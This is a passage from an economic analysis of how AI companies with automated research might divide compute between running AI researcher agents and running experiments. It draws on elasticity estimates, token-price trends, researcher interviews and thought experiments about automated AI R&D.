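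A comment on Davidson's post objects to the formula that both sides use. Its example is a company with today's compute but only one researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. If that company applied the formula with the same starting assumption of balance, it would conclude that unlimited talent could make its progress only a few times faster, even though real companies with the same compute are already far ahead of it. The formula also limits what compute alone can add, yet compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years. The objection means that a ceiling calculated from σ alone depends on an unstated assumption about how scarce each input is now, though it does not show that σ is high.

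Davidson and Epoch AI disagree less about the split between inference and experiments than their ceilings suggest. The table again starts from a 50:50 split.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on pace of progress | Inference share after a tenfold fall in c | After a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 24% | 3% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 34% | 12% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 41% | 24% |
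| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 45% | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | none | 50% | 50% |

If ρ is between −0.4 and 0, the best inference share after a tenfold fall in the cost of AI researchers would be between 34% and 50%. Both sides of the argument therefore imply that the share should fall or stay level as researchers become cheaper. It would rise only if σ were above 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's main estimate on raw compute.

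These ceilings apply only if experiment compute stays fixed. A company that began with half its compute on AI researchers could move most of that half to experiments once the researchers cost almost nothing. At ρ = −0.2, that would raise the ceiling from 32 to 64.

### An exponent of about two-thirds

If σ is 1, the best share of the budget for experiments equals the exponent a, whatever AI researchers cost. Two rough lines of evidence suggest that a is about two-thirds.

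One estimate of the exponent on compute comes from what companies spend. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes at the margin. If compute makes up 59% to 75% of research spending and researchers make up the rest, the exponent on compute is about 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues cite a compatible estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models.

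The other estimate is an offhand guess from inside a company. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought that ten times the compute might make the programme about five times faster. That would imply an exponent of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. The guess covers all the programme's compute, including the training of final models.

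With a = 2/3 and σ = 1, a company whose researchers were all AI systems should spend a third of its research compute on running them. Values of a from 59% to 75% put that share between 41% and 25%. A much lower share today, such as the 4% estimated for Anthropic, is consistent with this because it leaves out the salaries of human researchers.

The two-thirds figure describes current spending, and it stays constant only if σ is 1. If inference starts at one-third of spending, a tenfold fall in c would lower its best share to 14% at σ = 0.5 and raise it to 83% at σ = 2.

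Compute's initial share of spending, a, also affects Davidson's calculation, which gives compute a weight of one-half. Under the same formula, the ceiling on the pace is a^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, raising a from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 times the current pace to about 7.6 times, while reducing a to one-third raises the ceiling to 243 times. Uncertainty about a therefore matters as much in this calculation as the disagreement over ρ.

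### Can spending shares reveal a or σ?

According to Cunningham and colleagues, spending shares can stand in for these parameters if a company minimises its costs and doubling every input would double research effort. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage rise in effort from 1% more of that input. If the company doesn't minimise costs, its spending still reflects its beliefs about each input's value, but those beliefs may be wrong.

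They use this rule to connect the inference share to the pace of AI progress. In their model, the effect of better AI on research effort equals γ × S, where S is the share of all R&D spending, salaries included, that goes to researcher inference. The parameter γ measures how large an increase in the number of AI researchers would match a given gain in capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that scale γ is roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers.

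In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if one extra index point raised research effort by more than 15%. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, the inference share S would have to be between 50% and 100%, though they do not draw this conclusion. They estimate the current effect separately, at about 9% per point, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over 16 index points. By the formula, that would need an inference share of 30% to 60%, far above the estimate for Anthropic even before adding salaries. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. γ may also be too low, since it comes from older models, or companies may still be spending less on inference than would be best.

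Small research agents meet the conditions for this rule much less often than companies do. In an experiment by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this high share to its own set-up, which gave the agents continuous access to four H100 machines, so they ran many experiments, "likely inefficiently". Agents that had to pay for each GPU-hour might have run far fewer, so the share is weak evidence that the elasticity a is between 0.7 and 0.9, even though that range is roughly in line with two-thirds.

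Estimating σ takes at least two observations at different prices. For example, if c falls tenfold and a company's best inference share falls from 50% to 40%, the formula gives σ = 0.82. The first AI Scientist seems to provide two such observations, because switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek Coder cut a run's token bill from $250 to $10 and left its GPU bill about the same. If price explains the whole difference in token cost, researchers became 25 times cheaper and the ratio of experiment spending to inference spending rose 25-fold, which gives σ = 0 (perfect complements).

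The result is an artefact of the design. The system had the same limits on ideas and experiments whatever the tokens cost, so it could not have shown any substitution. ResearchGym has the same problem because it limits API spending and time separately.

Company data can mislead in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less. If researchers became 3.6 times cheaper over those months, in line with Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall, the formula would give σ = 4.6. More likely, coding agents became able to do work they had previously failed at. In the model, that is a change in a or a much larger fall in c, and we can't distinguish either from a high σ with these figures alone.

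Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and propose experiments inside AI companies. The best experiment, though they expect it to be expensive, would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less and more directly measure the substitution that matters for the inference share. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

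The answers to those survey questions would help estimate a more than σ. If compute and labour each account for half of spending, doubling compute alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.46 at σ = 2. Few managers could tell these factors apart. Asking about a tenfold increase in compute would separate the three cases much better, since the factors are then 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, but managers would have less experience to base their answers on.

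## Which changes would move the split as automation matures?

Larger experiments and falling prices for a given level of model ability shift spending towards experiments, while rising token use and more careful planning shift it towards inference. Several of these changes amount to a factor of three or more a year, so the split could move quickly in either direction. The effects of changing costs would reverse if the elasticity of substitution between inference and experiments, σ, were above 1.

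### Cheaper ability, more expensive frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the price of reaching a given benchmark score changed. It multiplies the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest token prices on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025, and leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The paper summarises the decline as 5- to 10-fold a year. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the estimate is 4.7-fold, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price there may not have fallen at all.

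To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should include little profit, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold per year. This figure is the better one to use for a company that runs its agents and experiments on the same chips. Outside customers also benefit when competition reduces providers' profit margins.

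Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. New record-holding models tend to be larger and reason for longer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result becomes ten times as expensive. The evidence is thin, since the frontier sample has only five to seven models per benchmark.

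Inference costs fall for a research system that keeps doing the same work with the cheapest adequate model, but rise for one that always uses the newest top-scoring model. A system on a fixed budget can still get better models. With the cost of a run held constant, GPQA-Diamond scores improved at about half their usual rate, and progress on the other two benchmarks slowed much less.

Newer estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also puts the fall at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The later model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 13-fold a year is the highest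 of the group.

At the low end, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted list prices per token fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and that the fall stopped in the first seven months of 2026. The estimates that show a faster fall are more relevant to a research system that can switch models, because they follow the cheapest model that reaches a given standard, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu also found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but that test covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, so it can't refute that estimate.

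The table applies these rates for one year to a system that starts with a 50% inference share and changes nothing else.

| Change over one year | Factor | Inference share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed benchmark score gets cheaper | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 17% to 9% |
| The same, from better algorithms alone | 3 times cheaper | 25% |
| Quality-adjusted list prices fall, as in Zhu's index | 1.7 times cheaper | 38% |
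| The best available model costs more to run | 3 to 18 times as expensive | 75% to 95% |

A chip shortage could interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that one is probably near and would raise the price of the most capable models. A shortage would presumably raise GPU rents too, so its effect on the split is unclear. Running models and training them may become more efficient at different rates, which would move the split towards whichever improved more slowly.

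### More tokens per task

Agents use many more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents cost far more than models that answer questions about code or discuss it in a chat, mainly because of the text the agents read. Costs also varied widely between tasks and between repeated runs of the same task, so a few runs give a poor estimate of a system's average cost.

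Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one AI system's attempt at a large task in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. At the standard rate, that money would rent almost three H100s for the same period. A research agent that used tokens at this pace would spend more on inference than on experiments unless it kept at least three H100s reserved throughout.

Inference spending is growing fastest inside AI companies. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The first amount is enough to rent 12.5 H100s around the clock, and the second about 146. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, since twelve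 more doublings would take the median researcher's usage to about $2.5 million a day.

Much of this growth comes from researchers handing more of their work to agents. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its research staff until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Handing over existing work raises the inference share only until agents do all of it. After that, growth would have to come from running more agents or using more tokens for the same work.

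Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent may spend more on tokens. The agent may take on a task that would have taken a person longer, or it may spend more on the same task. Suppose an agent spends $10 on tokens for a research task with one experiment. If it takes on a project ten times as large, with ten experiments, it may spend $100 on tokens, but inference's share of the total cost stays the same. If it instead spends $50 on tokens for the original task, still with one experiment, that share rises.

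Redwood Research suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from AI systems completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. Its graphs use invented data, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement. If it is right, bills like the one for MirrorCode are weak evidence of how inference per experiment has changed.

Reinforcement learning may keep increasing the number of tokens that frontier models use per task. Epoch AI accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that this training helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. But once a model can do a task, the cost of doing it can fall quickly. In Epoch AI's example, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later at the fastest recent rate of decline. A company whose research always depends on the newest abilities would keep paying the initial prices.

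### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training runs grow as fast and a useful trial must stay at 1% of their size, the $1.7 million trial in the earlier example would cost $5 million to $7 million a year later. An agent might need no more tokens to plan the larger trial, in which case an inference share of 50% would fall to 20–25%. Compute spending also covers serving customers, so training runs may grow more slowly.

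Small experiments can miss effects that appear only in larger models. An AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. This method, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

That example may depend more on a model's ability than on its size, and training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future company that can train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in about 15,000 H100-hours. At the standard rate of $2 per H100-hour, that costs $30,000, less than 2% of the $1.7 million trial. Experiments could shrink each year if researchers need only a sufficiently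 capable model to test an idea, but they have to grow if researchers need to know whether a method still works at the size of the next flagship model. Companies probably run both kinds of experiment, and no public data show the mix.

### How far could better planning stretch compute?

Forethought's report covers interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked each to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on progress, and one said experiments were already queuing for compute.

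The table gives their estimates of how much each improvement would speed up the experimental part of a project. The last column is based on how long they thought it would take to make roughly ten years of normal progress, or the progress of the nearest period they gave an answer for.

| Researcher | Better experiment design | No bugs | Smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace of progress |
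|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15× | 1.3× | 1.05× | 2–2.5× |
| 2 | Less than from removing bugs | 1.5–2× | More than from removing bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2–4× | 2–5× | 10× | 20× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" faster | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 1.1–1.15× | 1.05× | 1.15–1.2× | 5–10× |

The disagreement over experiment design matters most for the split. One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve on their choices. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could help a great deal.

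These estimates suggest how much inference better planning could justify. Suppose a company spends *E* on experiments, and extra inference for planning would let it learn the same things with only *E*/*s*. It could spend up to *E* × (1 − 1/*s*) on that inference without raising its total cost, and at that limit inference would make up 1 − 1/*s* of the total. A 1.15-fold gain from better design would justify an inference share of at most 13%, while gains of two- to fivefold would justify up to 50% to 80%. These limits assume that compute savings would be about as large as the time savings the researchers estimated.

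Even the smallest of these gains, a 1.1-fold reduction in compute, would save about $155,000 on a $1.7 million trial. That is roughly 50,000 times AlphaLab's token cost per experiment, so it would pay for a lot of planning, though an agent may not be able to achieve that saving.

Researchers also told Forethought that coding time, rather than compute, usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would let companies run many more of them. Small experiments tend to have high inference shares, so running more of them would raise a company's overall inference share even if the cost of each experiment stayed the same. Large experiments would probably benefit less, because researchers already remove most bugs in smaller trial runs.

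Five people from the interviewers' professional networks are too few to settle any of these questions, and they answered before coding agents became common. The scenario also gave the AI copies their own compute in addition to the normal supply, so the interviewees didn't have to say how many experiments they would give up to run more copies.

### Assuming one-fifth for researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment compares three companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute in total. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI copies each work 50 times as fast as a person.

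Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the year or less. He argues that if removing that much labour slows research about tenfold, adding a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is 20-fold. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks scarce compute would prevent AutomatedCorp from going much faster should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

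The argument fails if today's companies already balance labour and compute, since losing labour would then hurt much more than gaining it would help. Similarly, a wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from 100 times the usual amount. Greenblatt doubts that such a balance matters much here and, like the comment on Davidson's post, points to the enormous past growth in research compute. But that growth took more than a decade, so researchers had time to adapt their methods.

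Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses one-fifth of its 10 million H100s to run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, or ten chips per copy. Each copy works 50 times as fast as a person, so a copy working at human speed would need a fifth of an H100.

The evidence supports the estimate of compute per researcher more than the one-fifth share. The number and speed of the copies come from AI 2027, and Greenblatt says his own estimates are similar. He also compares his result, a fifth of a second of H100 time per second of human thought, with an estimate for the human brain, which may be 0.1 to 1 seconds. But the thought experiment doesn't test whether one-fifth is the best share. With the same compute per copy, the company could run 100,000 copies on a tenth of its compute or 400,000 on two-fifths.

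Also, one-fifth of all compute equals an inference share of 20% only if the rest goes to experiments. If serving customers and training final models took half of the company's compute, 30% would be left for experiments and the inference share would be 40%.

### Limits on adding more agents

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at once. A second identical factory can double the output of robots, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little. The limit depends on how well people or machines can divide research into separate tasks and combine the results. Tools such as systems for coordinating teams of agents can raise it, but developing those tools is itself research and takes time.

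Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is hard to divide. First, some work has to happen in order. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips can support more runs at once but can't shorten a run without limit. Second, researchers need to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on priorities.

AI agents have an advantage because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In ResearchGym, for example, an agent proposed the same combination of standard techniques in more than 20 runs.

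If a company reaches Trammell's limit on the number of agents it can use well, agents that need less compute will lower the inference share. Suppose the limit is 1,000 agents, and running them takes half of the company's research compute. If each agent comes to need a tenth as much compute and the limit stays the same, the 1,000 agents will take only 5%. The rest can go to experiments, although experiments that must run one after another will eventually stop benefiting from more compute. Because the limit doesn't apply to the agents' ability, the company could also use the freed compute to make them smarter or faster, which would keep the inference share higher.

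Before the limit is reached, each extra agent may add less than the one before. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by raising the growth in AutomatedCorp's workforce to the power of 0.3, so 50 times as many researchers count as only about 3.2 times as much labour. At that exponent, doubling the number of agents adds 23% to effective labour but doubles the token bill.

Coordination can become expensive as teams of agents grow. If every agent writes a 1,000-token report after each experiment and reads everyone else's, an agent in a team of ten reads about 9,000 tokens per round, which costs less than 5 cents at $5 per million tokens. In a team of 1,000, each agent reads almost a million tokens per round, which costs about $5. Summaries would reduce this cost but might leave out something useful. Until better coordination tools are available, a larger team could spend a larger share of its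 budget on inference without making better use of its experiments.

The benefit of adding agents is an open empirical question. Trammell suggests giving teams of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit.

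### When the experiment is inference

In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at a task can take more computing time than updating the model. Even someone monitoring the chips could therefore mistake an experiment on a new reinforcement-learning method for serving customers or running research agents.

How inference is counted still depends on its purpose. Suppose an agent spends $3 planning an experiment in which another model makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts total 640 million tokens, which cost $640 at $1 per million. Nearly all the money pays for inference, but the inference share as defined here is only 0.5%, because the $640 pays for running the model under study and so counts as an experiment cost. The fraction of chips generating text would be close to 100%.

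Longer reasoning therefore raises the cost of both inference and experiments. If the model under study doubles the length of its attempts, the experiment costs $1,280, while planning it may still cost $3. Gundlach and colleagues report that even an ordinary test, SWE-bench Verified, now costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, and they expect the cost of reinforcement learning to follow the cost of evaluation. The 3- to 18-fold annual rise in frontier costs could move the split towards experiments in research on reasoning models, if the models under study lengthen their answers faster than the agents do.

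Synthetic data is harder to classify when the same text is both research and training data. One researcher told Forethought in an interview that the best use for most AI workers might be to write training data. Large groups would try to make scientific progress on a problem, and the next model would learn to imitate their combined output. If a company would have run those agents for the research anyway, their tokens count as researcher inference, and only the later training counts as experiment compute. If it ran them mainly to produce training data, their tokens count as experiment compute too. A company reporting its inference share would have to choose a rule for such cases, and if they were common enough, the choice could change the reported share more than any of the price trends.
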